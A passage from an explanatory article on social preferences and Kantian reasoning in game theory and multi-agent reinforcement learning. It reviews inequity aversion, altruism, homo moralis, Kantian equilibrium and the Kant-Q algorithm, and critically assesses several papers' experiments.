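Cooperating is never a best reply to a defector, because it brings −5α, which is at most 0, while defecting brings 1. Guilt can therefore remove the greed from the Prisoner's Dilemma (the incentive to defect against a cooperator) but not the fear (the incentive to defect against a defector), which envy increases. Two players with β above 0.4 are in a Stag Hunt and can end up at either of its two equilibria.

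The outcome then depends on trust. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p does better by cooperating when

p(5β − 2) ≥ (1 − p)(1 + 5α).

With β = 0.6 and no envy, p must be at least 0.5. If α is also 0.6, p must be at least 0.8, so envy makes cooperation harder to reach in a single round. But inequity aversion, unlike altruism, protects a player who expects the other to defect, because that player will defect too and get 1 point instead of 0.

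### The first learning agents with these utilities

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) made learning agents altruistic in Stag Hunts, where selfish learners often settle on the safe action. Suppose each agent gets 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −1 for hunting alone. A selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 2/3, while an agent that counts both payoffs equally needs a probability of only 1/3. They proved that making even one of the two agents more altruistic enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. In their simulations of the basic game, one altruistic agent helped almost as much as two. However, they warned that a partner may exploit an altruistic agent in a social dilemma.

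Hughes and colleagues applied inequity aversion to dilemmas that unfold over time and space. Five agents with neural networks moved around a grid, so cooperating was a pattern of behaviour they had to learn. Later researchers have reused both of their games:

- In Cleanup, apples are worth 1 each but grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in an empty patch. Each agent gains by picking quickly, while the group gains from restraint.

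In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that costs it 1 point and fines the agent it hits 50.

Agents in these games earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards step by step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that shrinks slightly at every step before the new reward is added, and used these totals in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. An agent is penalized for the same lead at every step until the lead fades. If totals shrink by 2.5% per step, one apple eventually counts 40 times, so the weights are not comparable with the threshold of 0.4 in the single-round game. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

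Guilt worked better in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. Groups of five guilty agents learned to keep the river clean, with two of them doing most of the cleaning, but this worked only when a large share of the group was guilty. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough, because it fined the agents that picked too much. With two players, fining someone far ahead narrows the gap by 49 points, which outweighs the 1 point the envious agent loses if α is above about 0.02. The fines used up a large part of what the group earned.

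Delaying the penalties for inequality removed their benefit. This suggests that inequity aversion helped partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later. It cannot help in this way in a game with only one round.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) varied the mix of social value orientations in populations of agents. Social value orientation is a concept from social psychology that describes how someone weighs their own outcomes against those of others. Agents trained in mixed populations learned more general and higher-performing behaviour than agents trained in uniform ones.

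This early work left four problems. Altruism can leave one agent doing all the work, while inequity aversion gives agents little reason to produce more for the group. Comparing raw rewards is misleading when agents have unequal opportunities. Researchers usually set the weights by hand. Agents also had to see one another's rewards. Four papers from 2026 each address one of these problems.

### Combining altruism with fairness

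Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a conference manuscript that became public in July 2026, put both motives into one formula:

u = (w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here w is the weight on one's own reward, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an altruist's weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, until it is the only one that counts. (Wei and colleagues write that agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but by their formula this happens at ρ = 1.)

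Their main experiment used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, these values make exploiting a cooperator worth only 0.01, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0.84, slightly less than the 1 from mutual defection, so the game is a Stag Hunt. With the same w but no concern for fairness, cooperating with a defector would be worth 3.5 and cooperation would be dominant, so a concern for fairness can stop even a strong altruist from accepting exploitation.

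Wei and colleagues applied the formula to expected future rewards and trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time. The table shows results from ten runs per method. On the two equality scales, 1 means equal shares and 0 means one agent has everything or does all the work.

| Agents | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
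|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 |
| Rewarded with the pair's average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

The agents that received the pair's average reward earned the same no matter who got the apples, and one of them cleaned while the other ate nearly everything. The inequity-averse agents shared more evenly but produced less than half as much as the agents with the combined utility. Further runs separated the two motives. More altruism led to more cleaning, while more concern for fairness left the amount of cleaning about the same but spread the work and the apples more evenly.

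The combination therefore fixes the problem for pairs of agents in this game. Other evidence is weaker. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs. In Harvest, agents with the combined utility earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity-averse agents, but this comparison used a single random seed. Among five agents in Harvest, the concern for fairness made no clear difference except at an extreme setting. Wei and colleagues also chose w and ρ separately for each game. Some of the combined utility's advantage may come from looking ahead, because the inequity-averse agents compared past rewards.

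### Fairness between unequal players

Inequity aversion treats any gap in rewards as unfair, even if it comes from one player's starting advantage. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The table gives each sentence as a negative payoff, with the first offender's listed first.

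| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First offender cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First offender defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Both prisoners have the usual selfish reasons to defect. Suppose they are also equally averse to inequity. The repeat offender is worse off in all four outcomes, so they never feel guilt. Defecting always narrows the gap by three years, so envy adds 3α to their gain from defecting. The first offender is always better off, and a guilt weight β above 1/3 makes cooperating their best reply to either action. In the only equilibrium, the repeat offender therefore defects while the first offender cooperates, even though both care equally about fairness.

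Demir and colleagues make three changes. The main one rescales each agent's reward between the lowest and highest rewards that agent has received, and compares agents only by their rescaled rewards. Both prisoners then have 0.67 after mutual cooperation and 0.33 after mutual defection, so neither is behind unless one exploits the other. The second change lets the designer give a stronger social motive to agents with more influence over the others. The third lets agents work with local information, so that each agent learns how its visible neighbours are doing and receives from them what they last knew about everyone else.

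The researchers tested these changes on two kinds of deep Q-learning agent, which replace the table of estimates in Q-learning with a neural network. One kind was inequity-averse, and the other had a social value orientation, expressed as a target angle. The second kind's reward fell as the gap widened between this target and the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. A target of 45 degrees favours equal rewards.

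In one version of Harvest, apples were worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. The low-reward agents with ordinary inequity aversion lost so much from being behind that they stopped moving. Those with a social value orientation aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, and a hit in this version removes an agent for 25 steps, which narrows the gap. With the three changes, both groups took part in the harvest and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others. The changes also helped in a two-agent game called Coins, where taking a coin of the other agent's colour rewards the taker but reduces the other agent's reward by more. Agents with the corrected inequity aversion learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and did so faster than ordinary inequity-averse agents.

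These results support the claim that raw comparisons can reward defection, and the correction worked in each of the unequal games that Demir and colleagues tried. But the scale depends on what an agent has received, so an agent that others have always exploited may have a low maximum and appear to be doing well. The designer must also decide in advance, without guidance from the formula, how much more to ask of influential agents.

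### Taking the weight of guilt from human data

Hughes and colleagues found their weights by trying many combinations. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used simulated evolution to set them instead. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one such weight in people.

Mehta and Shah used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes the choice affected only the participant, sometimes it also affected a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad outcome lowered this rating when the participant had chosen and when the partner had chosen. They used the difference between the two estimates, 1.118, as the weight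 of guilt, w.

They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. If the deciding agent chose the lottery and its partner's payoff r fell below the lottery's expected value EV, the decider lost w × (EV − r) from its reward. Unlike inequity aversion, this guilt penalty depends on responsibility. An agent is not penalized for a gap it did not cause, or for doing better than its partner after a safe choice.

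| Weight of guilt | Share of safe choices | Combined return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from the human data) | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% | – |

The agents with the estimated weight came closest to the human rate, but this is weak evidence for the method. The standard error of the estimate is 7.39, so a 95% interval, from about −13 to 16, includes every weight in the table. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They call the method "neurally grounded" in the paper's subtitle, and the participants were in a brain scanner, but the calculation uses only the participants' choices, outcomes and ratings.

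The units also don't match. The estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents' weight multiplies a shortfall in payoff. The calculation doesn't convert one into the other, so a happiness scale from 0 to 10 would have produced a weight of 0.11 and much more risky play.

The close match may also have little to do with guilt. Many people avoid risk even when only their own money is at stake, whereas agents that maximise average reward do not. Fitting a guilt weight to the overall rate of safe choices attributes the whole difference between people and agents to guilt. Mehta and Shah also ran training only once for each weight and tried none above 1.118, so a higher weight might have matched even better. Setting weights from human data is a reasonable aim, and economists have estimated altruism and inequity aversion from choices in games, but this experiment does not achieve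 it.

### Caring about rewards that agents cannot see

Altruism and inequity aversion require an agent to know what the others receive. A simulation can easily provide this information, but agents outside one rarely have it. Demir and colleagues reduce the requirement, although their agents still find out how well visible neighbours are doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes it. Each agent learns from its own experience which events bring a reward, then uses this to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. An agent that has eaten apples can infer that another agent eating an apple has gained 1 point.

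An agent can add the estimates to its reward, or leave the reward unchanged and use the estimates to decide which of its actions to reinforce. The first method suited inequity aversion, as long as the agent also estimated what the others would soon earn. Otherwise, an agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one cleaning the river, although the cleaner would soon have apples too. The second method generally worked better for altruism.

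Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with agents that saw the true rewards. The table gives the total reward per episode for five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest, averaged over eight runs, with the poorest agent's reward in brackets.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 (5.4) | 211 (27.9) |
| Altruistic, true rewards | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Altruistic, estimated rewards | 1,286 (83.1) | 416 (8.5) |
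| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 (95.9) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 (251.5) | 271 (0.3) |

In Cleanup, agents did not need to see one another's rewards. The altruists with true rewards produced the most, but their poorest agent got nothing in every run. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards produced about 12% less and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also did better than the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, though probably because they looked ahead. When they did not look ahead, their total was about half as large.

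The results in Harvest are less convincing. Altruists that used other players' true rewards earned far more in total than those that used estimates, but one agent took about 560 of their 657 points. The large negative total for inequity aversion came from agents fining one another. Control agents that ignored the others and only rescaled their own rewards earned 302 points in total, and the poorest of them got 31.2, more than the poorest agent under any other method. Some of the altruists' gain over selfish agents may therefore not come from altruism.

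The method still requires a lot of information. During training, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions, and the same events must reward all of them. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a small window, the altruists in Cleanup produced about as much as before, but the inequity-averse agents earned nothing. These agents still estimated past rewards accurately, but they failed to forecast future rewards because another agent's window showed a part of the map they had not learned to value from that position.

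In another test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples at 2 instead of 1, so the others' estimates of their rewards were wrong. Among inequity-averse agents, the poorest member still ended up better off when the agents used estimates (224) than when they knew the true rewards (117). But no method, even those that revealed the true rewards, gave noticeably more apples to the agents that valued them more.

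A third game, Escape Room, shows how hard it is to share a loss that only some agents have to take. At least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before the others can leave through a door and earn 10 each. The third agent to pull loses 1 but raises the average reward of the other four by 5, so in a single round an altruism weight of 0.2 on that average would be enough to offset the loss. Selfish agents never learned to escape. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

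Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated earnings in past episodes and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. All five now escaped in some episodes, and even the poorest gained 1.27 per episode on average instead of losing 1. The record gave agents a reason to share the pulling, but the total fell to 13.1 because they chose independently whether to pull and had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three did so only 18% of the time. In a similar test with altruistic agents, giving every agent the same accurate record of past earnings did not recover the loss.

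## Asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way

Kant's categorical imperative is the rule to act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. Unlike an altruist or an inequity-averse player, someone who follows it can consider only their own payoffs, asking what they would get if everyone made the same choice. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, they would get 3 points if everyone cooperated and 1 if everyone defected, so the test favours cooperating. Economists have formalised this test either by making the imagined outcome part of a player's utility or by making it the only thing the player considers.

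### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player whose utility from playing x against y is

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, and k, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of morality. The first term is the actual payoff, and the second is the payoff if the other player also played x. A player with this utility chooses as if the other player would copy them with probability k. The formula comes from a study of which preferences evolution would favour.

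| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | (1 − k)S + kR = 3k |
| **Defect** | (1 − k)T + kP = 5 − 4k | P = 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

(1 − k)S + kR ≥ P, that is, k ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3.

Against a cooperator, the condition is

R ≥ (1 − k)T + kP, that is, k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The second threshold equals the lowest probability of another round at which the Grim strategy can sustain cooperation between selfish players. In both cases, the prospect of mutual defection offsets the temptation to take 5 points, but selfish players expect this outcome in later rounds if they defect, whereas moralists only imagine it.

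Two players with the same k between 1/3 and 1/2 are in a game of Chicken. If the payoffs are instead 5, 4, 2 and 0, a player cooperates against a defector when k is above 1/2 and against a cooperator when k is above 1/3, so two players with the same k between those thresholds are in a Stag Hunt. Homo moralis can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when k is below 1, contrary to Istrate's claim that it acts selfishly unless k = 1.

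Altruists and moralists have different thresholds because they count different losses. When defecting on a cooperator, an altruist counts the 3 points the other player loses, while a moralist counts the 4-point gap between defecting alone and defecting together. The moralist therefore needs a weight of 1/2 to cooperate with a cooperator, compared with 2/3 for the altruist. Against a defector, the altruist needs the smaller weight, 1/4 compared with 1/3 for the moralist.

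These thresholds assume that players cannot randomise. Moralists in this game sometimes prefer to randomise, because they imagine the other player independently randomising in the same way, so that the two sometimes choose different actions. When they do, a player gets 2.5 points on average (the mean of T and S), which is more than the mean of R and P, 2. By Alger and Weibull's formula, moralists who can randomise always defect when k is at most 1/4 and always cooperate when it is at least 2/3. In between, they cooperate with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 2/3 at k = 1/2. These limits are the same as the altruist's thresholds, so morality no longer has an advantage over altruism against a cooperator.

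### Threats and customs

Alger and Weibull (2017) show in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that moral concern can make cooperation harder to sustain in repeated play. One of their examples doubles every payoff in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. When k = 0.2, two moralists can sustain cooperation with Grim if the probability of another round is at least 0.375, compared with 0.5 for selfish players. When k = 0.4, Grim fails however likely another round is, because its threat to defect forever isn't credible. A moralist would get a utility of 1.2 from cooperating with a defector and only 1 from also defecting. When k is at least 0.5, players who choose between the two pure actions need no threat to sustain cooperation.

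Altruists have a wider gap, from 1/4 to 2/3, in which Grim fails. Alger and Weibull write that moralists have no such gap when T − R exceeds P − S, as it does here, but their formulas imply that the gap exists exactly when this condition holds.

Morality has a clearer advantage over altruism when people are stuck with a bad custom. Suppose each person earns b for every other person who follows custom B with them, and a larger amount, a, for every other person who follows custom A with them. If everyone else follows B, an altruist will too, because switching alone would leave both them and the others worse off. A moralist will switch to A if k exceeds b/a.

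A few moralists can then lead the rest to switch. If A is worth four times as much as B, people with k above 0.25 switch to A even if no one else does. People with k = 0.1 follow once about 13% of the others have switched, and selfish people follow at 20%. But a lone moralist among selfish people may only disrupt coordination, leaving everyone worse off.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer leaves the players' utility alone and changes how they choose. In a talk, Roemer (2018) contrasted two questions. A Nash player asks which strategy is best given what the others are doing, and a Kantian player asks which single strategy they would most like everyone to play. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as a strategy a* for which

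V(a*, …, a*) ≥ V(a, …, a) for every strategy a,

where V is the payoff to each player. In a symmetric game, one where swapping the players only swaps their payoffs, everyone gives the same answer to the Kantian question. If the only choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperating and defecting, the answer is to cooperate because R > P. T and S don't matter.

The two models coincide when k = 1, since homo moralis then considers only π(x, x). If randomising is not allowed, anyone with k above 1/2 also behaves like a Kantian in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, even against a defector. But if S fell from 0 to −6, making exploitation worse for the cooperator, the threshold against a defector would rise from 0.33 to 0.78. A moralist with k = 0.6 would then defect against defectors, while a Kantian would still cooperate.

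Roemer argues that Kantians need not care about others. People in the same situation cooperate because it serves their own interests, as when two hunters can catch a deer only together. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Istrate cites, objects that this is magical thinking, since it treats one person's choice as if it could bring about everyone else's. The objection is strong if self-interest is the only motive, because a selfish player still gains by defecting even though both players prefer universal cooperation.

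The tax law scholar Daniel Shaviro (2019) describes a different Kantian in a blog post. This person does what would be best if everyone did it, and does so because it is right, without supposing that their decision affects anyone else's. They avoid magical thinking but have a moral motive, which Roemer wanted to do without. Homo moralis avoids magical thinking in the same way. It values the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, but knows what its actual payoff is.

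Both models assume that a player universalises, or does so to a fixed degree. In the public goods game in *Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025), each player instead chooses between universalising and selfishness, as well as how to act. Players randomise in the symmetric equilibrium. Cooperation increases with the factor by which the game multiplies contributions, though at a diminishing rate.

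Universalising is most useful with shared resources. Someone who spends another hour fishing on a lake catches more fish but reduces everyone's catch per hour. A selfish fisher counts only their own share of that loss, whereas a Kantian imagines everyone fishing for another hour and so counts the whole loss. Roemer proves that if all the fishers have the same preferences, the resulting amount of fishing is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other allocation of fish and work would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

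### How Kant-Q learns

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns Kantian equilibrium into a form of Q-learning for symmetric games. Each agent starts without knowing the payoffs. After every round, it observes its own reward, the new state, and a match bit, which is 1 if every agent took the same action and 0 otherwise.

As in ordinary Q-learning, an agent's table has one entry for each state and action, but here the entry is the estimated long-run reward if every agent takes that action in that state. For example, Q(CC, D) is the estimated long-run reward if everyone defects after a round of mutual cooperation. The table has no entries for outcomes in which agents choose different actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores. It updates the entry for the action it took with the usual Q-learning rule if the match bit is 1, and otherwise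 leaves the table unchanged.

The example below uses the same learning rate (α = 0.5), discount factor (γ = 0.9) and starting estimates (0) as the earlier Q-learning example. The actual algorithm starts from random estimates and lowers α as an entry accumulates updates. The agent's own move comes first.

| Round | State | Moves | Match bit | r | Change to the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | C, C | 1 | 3 | Q(CC, C) rises from 0 to 1.5 |
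| 2 | CC | C, C | 1 | 3 | Q(CC, C) rises from 1.5 to 2.925 |
| 3 | CC | D, C | 0 | 5 | None |
| 4 | DC | D, D | 1 | 1 | Q(DC, D) rises from 0 to 0.5 |

An ordinary Q-learner would use the 5 points from round 3 to raise its estimate for defecting. Kant-Q discards them, so the gain from exploiting a cooperator never enters the table, and neither does the loss from being exploited. With enough practice, the estimate for cooperating in every state approaches 30, the value of 3 points per round forever. The estimate for defecting approaches 28, the value of one round of mutual defection followed by cooperation (1 + 0.9 × 30).

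Kant-Q agents, unlike ordinary Q-learners, do not have to relearn their estimates when the others change their behaviour. In a matched round, everyone takes the same action, so the expected reward and the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and that action. The agent therefore estimates the same values as it would if it chose the action for everyone. The others' learning affects which estimates it updates and how often, but not those values.

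The standard convergence proof for a single Q-learner therefore applies, provided that every table entry keeps receiving updates and the learning rate falls slowly enough to correct early errors but fast enough to average out random variation. All the agents' tables then converge to the same values, and the actions with the highest estimates form a Kantian equilibrium. But if two actions are tied, agents may keep choosing different ones indefinitely.

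This guarantee is about learning and doesn't show that cooperation is in an agent's interest. Kant-Q cooperates because its designers removed the experiences that would teach it to defect.

### Why Nash-Q and Friend-Q defect

Two older algorithms also extend Q-learning to several agents, but they keep an estimate for every combination of actions. They value the next state differently than Kant-Q does.

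Nash-Q uses the value of a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single-round game, so Nash-Q learns to defect.

Friend-Q uses the highest value among all combinations of actions, assuming that the other agents will help bring it about. For each agent, the best combination is to defect while the other cooperates, so both defect, expecting 5 points per round, and both get 1. Kant-Q also uses the highest value, but only among combinations in which everyone acts the same way, and the best of these is mutual cooperation.

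### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a fishery

Bharadwaj and colleagues first tested Kant-Q on the repeated game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with γ = 0.9. Agents explored independently for 300,000 rounds, acting at random half the time. In all five runs, Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in every state. Ordinary Q-learners and Friend-Q agents learned always to defect. The comparison may be unfair to selfish agents, because they can sustain cooperation at this γ, but heavy exploration makes it hard to learn since random defections disrupt it.

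Q-learners that received the pair's average reward also learned to cooperate, because cooperation is dominant for players who weight both payoffs equally. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore can't show whether universalising has any advantage over rewarding the common good.

The second test uses the fishery from GovSim, a simulation that other researchers built to see whether language models can share a resource. A full lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month, every agent asks for one of eight catches between 0 and 50 tons, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If almost nothing remains, the lake collapses permanently. The best shared policy is for each agent to take 10 tons a month from a full lake, which gives each agent 120 tons over 12 months.

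The table shows the results after a million training steps, averaged over five runs. Equality is 1 when all agents catch the same amount. For agents that received the average reward, the table shows the results for the exploration rate that gave the largest catch.

| Method | 5 agents: tons each, months survived, equality | 200 agents: tons each, months survived, equality |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120, 12, 1.00 | 120, 12, 1.00 |
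| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50, 5.4, 0.95 | 20, 1, 0.61 |
| Average reward | 113, 12, 0.70 | 48, 5.4, 0.59 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 20, 1, 0.90 | 20, 1, 0.87 |
| Friend-Q | 21, 1.2, 0.87 | – |

In groups of five, agents that received the average reward caught almost as much as possible but divided it unequally, as pairs with an average reward did in Cleanup. Kant-Q with shared exploration learns one catch size for everyone, so its agents share the catch equally.

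Kant-Q failed when agents explored independently. If no agent favours a particular catch, the probability that all five try it at once is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million. With 200 agents, this practically never happens, and the table stays close to its random starting values.

Shared exploration solves this problem. Before training, the agents agree on a seed for their random number generators, and during training they all take the same random action at every step. Every round is then a match, and 200 agents learn as fast as five.

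But the shared seed also makes Kant-Q's special rule unnecessary, because when the match bit is always 1, Kant-Q updates in the same way as ordinary Q-learning. Selfish Q-learners trained with a shared seed would therefore learn the same table, although Bharadwaj and colleagues did not run this comparison. The success with 200 agents shows what happens when agents only experience acting alike. It is much weaker evidence that Kant-Q can find cooperation among agents that explore separately, which it did only with two agents and two actions.

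### Roles and descriptions

The question "What if everyone did that?" has no clear answer until someone specifies the action. Shaviro notes that the right action is obvious in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which offers only two choices, and asks how a Kantian would identify it elsewhere.

The Battle of the Sexes game shows how much the description matters. A woman and a man want to spend the evening together, but she prefers dancing and he prefers boxing. In one of Roemer's examples, each gets 1 for going together to their own favourite, 0.75 for going together to the other's, 0.01 for going alone to their own favourite, and 0 for going alone to the other's. The table lists three descriptions of what they might universalise.

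| What both universalise | Result |
|---|---|
| Going to a named event, such as the dance | They disagree about which event everyone should choose |
| Going to one's own favourite with the best common probability, about 50% | 0.44 each on average |
| Tossing one coin together and going where it sends them | 0.875 each on average |

Kantian equilibrium doesn't determine which description to use. The second description makes the game symmetric, as the definition requires, but its payoff is about half that of the coin toss. Istrate proposes joint protocols like the coin toss, in which each player chooses the program they would want everyone to follow, and the program can use shared random numbers. This extension covers only games with a certain kind of symmetry, and it can leave players with many equally acceptable programs.

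Roemer makes some unequal games symmetric by imagining that chance assigns the roles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets to divide a dollar. A Kantian chooses the share x to keep that maximises ½u(x) + ½u(1 − x), where u is the utility of money. The answer is half, but only for people who dislike risk. If u rises in proportion to money, every division is equally good. The equal split insures people against losing the toss, so this justification no longer applies when they already know their roles.

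Roemer also applied this reasoning to an experiment with 34 pairs of students. The first player in each pair could send money to the second, the experimenters multiplied it, and the second could send some back. The Kantian strategy is for the first player to send everything and the second to divide the total equally. Eleven first players sent everything, and three of their partners returned the Kantian amount. Roemer takes the eleven players' choices as evidence of Kantian reasoning, but sending everything also makes sense for a selfish person who expects to get more back.

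For people with different preferences, Roemer defines other versions of Kantian equilibrium, in which players ask whether they would want everyone to change their effort by the same amount or the same percentage. These versions require actions that can vary continuously, such as hours of fishing, so they don't directly apply to a choice between cooperating and defecting.

### When acting alike is not the best outcome

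Even in a symmetric game, the best result may require people to act differently. If T rises from 5 to 9 in the running example, T + S exceeds 2R, and Kantians who can randomise no longer cooperate all the time. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects

3p² + 9p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 7p − 5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.7. Each then gets 3.45 points on average instead of 3, but one player exploits the other in 42% of rounds. Taking turns at exploiting each other would give each player 4.5. Roemer (2006), in *Kantian Allocations*, concludes that the categorical imperative implies cooperation only if the rewards of cooperating are large enough. Kant-Q considers only pure actions, so its agents would cooperate throughout and get 3.

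Platonia's Dilemma, devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a more extreme case. Twenty people may each enter a contest, and there is a prize only if exactly one of them does. If everyone enters or nobody does, nobody wins. The best strategy for everyone to share is to enter with a probability of 1/20, but then someone wins only 38% of the time. In Istrate's solution, each person picks a random number, and the sum of all the numbers determines who enters. Someone always wins, and everyone has the same 5% chance. This lets people follow the same program but take different actions, though they have to communicate first.

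Istrate also proves that finding the best common randomised strategy is NP-hard in two-player symmetric games with many actions, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. If several common actions are equally good, Kantians also need some way to agree on one. Two players who each choose at random between two such actions may get only half of what they would have got by both choosing the same one.

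### Playing against defectors

Kant-Q has no defence against agents that reason differently. Suppose an agent has finished training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with estimates of 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, and then meets a program that always defects. When the agent cooperates, the moves don't match, so the 0 points it receives don't change its estimates. If it defects while exploring, the moves match, but the update leaves the estimate for defecting at 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The agent keeps cooperating indefinitely, and the defector earns 5 points nearly every round.

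An untrained agent may do better, but only by accident. It never updates its estimates for cooperating, so its behaviour depends on their starting values. In the experiments, all estimates started between 0 and 1. Updates would soon raise the estimates for defecting above 1, and the agent would learn to defect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an agent test whether the others are Kantian and play a best reply if they are not. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantians have an advantage over Nash players only if they can identify whom they are playing, which supports the need for such a test.

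Another remedy is to universalise a policy instead of an action. If everyone followed Tit for Tat, starting with cooperation, everyone would get 3 points per round, just as if everyone always cooperated. Tit for Tat also limits the losses from meeting a defector. But as long as nobody makes mistakes, the Kantian test rates Tit for Tat and always cooperating equally, because it leaves out cases where someone else breaks the rule. Kant-Q also cannot represent Tit for Tat, because its table has no entry for the two players acting differently, as Tit for Tat requires after one exploits the other.

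### Copies of the same AI system

The assumption that everyone will act alike can be true of software, though it is doubtful for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that interacting AI agents may run the same code. Two copies of a program that receive the same information and have no independent randomness will make the same choice, so they can both get 3 points or both get 1, but neither can exploit the other. Hofstadter made a similar argument about perfectly rational people in 1983 and called it superrationality.

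The copies' choices are linked, which answers part of the charge of magical thinking, but decision theories disagree about what a copy should do. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so the theory still recommends defecting. Functional decision theory treats the decision as the output of a procedure that both copies run, and recommends cooperating.

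A developer who deploys a fleet of identical agents can bypass this dispute. The developer chooses for all of them, so the right way to design the program is to ask which action they should all take. Kant-Q is a way to find that action when the payoffs are unknown.

Suppose two copies are similar but not identical, and each makes the same choice as the other with probability q, whichever choice that is. An agent that cooperates can then expect 3q points, and one that defects can expect q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Differences in the copies' instructions, memories or random numbers could reduce q.

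Bharadwaj and colleagues overstate the case when they write that copies of one system naturally face one another in symmetric games. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, they share their code but have different payoffs and actions. Kant-Q suits a fleet whose members have the same task and draw on the same resource. Even then, the agents need a reliable match bit or a shared seed, and any outside agent with access to the resource can exploit them.

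## Rewarding learning agents for following rules and virtues

Kant-Q restricts what agents learn from but does not change their reward. Another approach keeps ordinary Q-learning and replaces the game's points with a reward for acting well. Tennant and colleagues defined such rewards for several ethical theories, then had the agents learn by playing one another. They knew of no earlier work in which agents with different moralities learned by playing each other in such games.

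### The moral rewards

The rewards draw on three traditions. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total good it produces, deontology by whether it respects a duty, and virtue ethics by the character traits it expresses. The table gives the reward each type of agent receives in every round.

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + other's payoff |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting if the other cooperated in the previous round; otherwise 0 |
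| Equality | 1 − (difference between the two payoffs) / (sum of the two payoffs) |
| Kindness | ξ for cooperating, 0 for defecting |
| Mixed | β × equality reward, plus 1 − β for cooperating |

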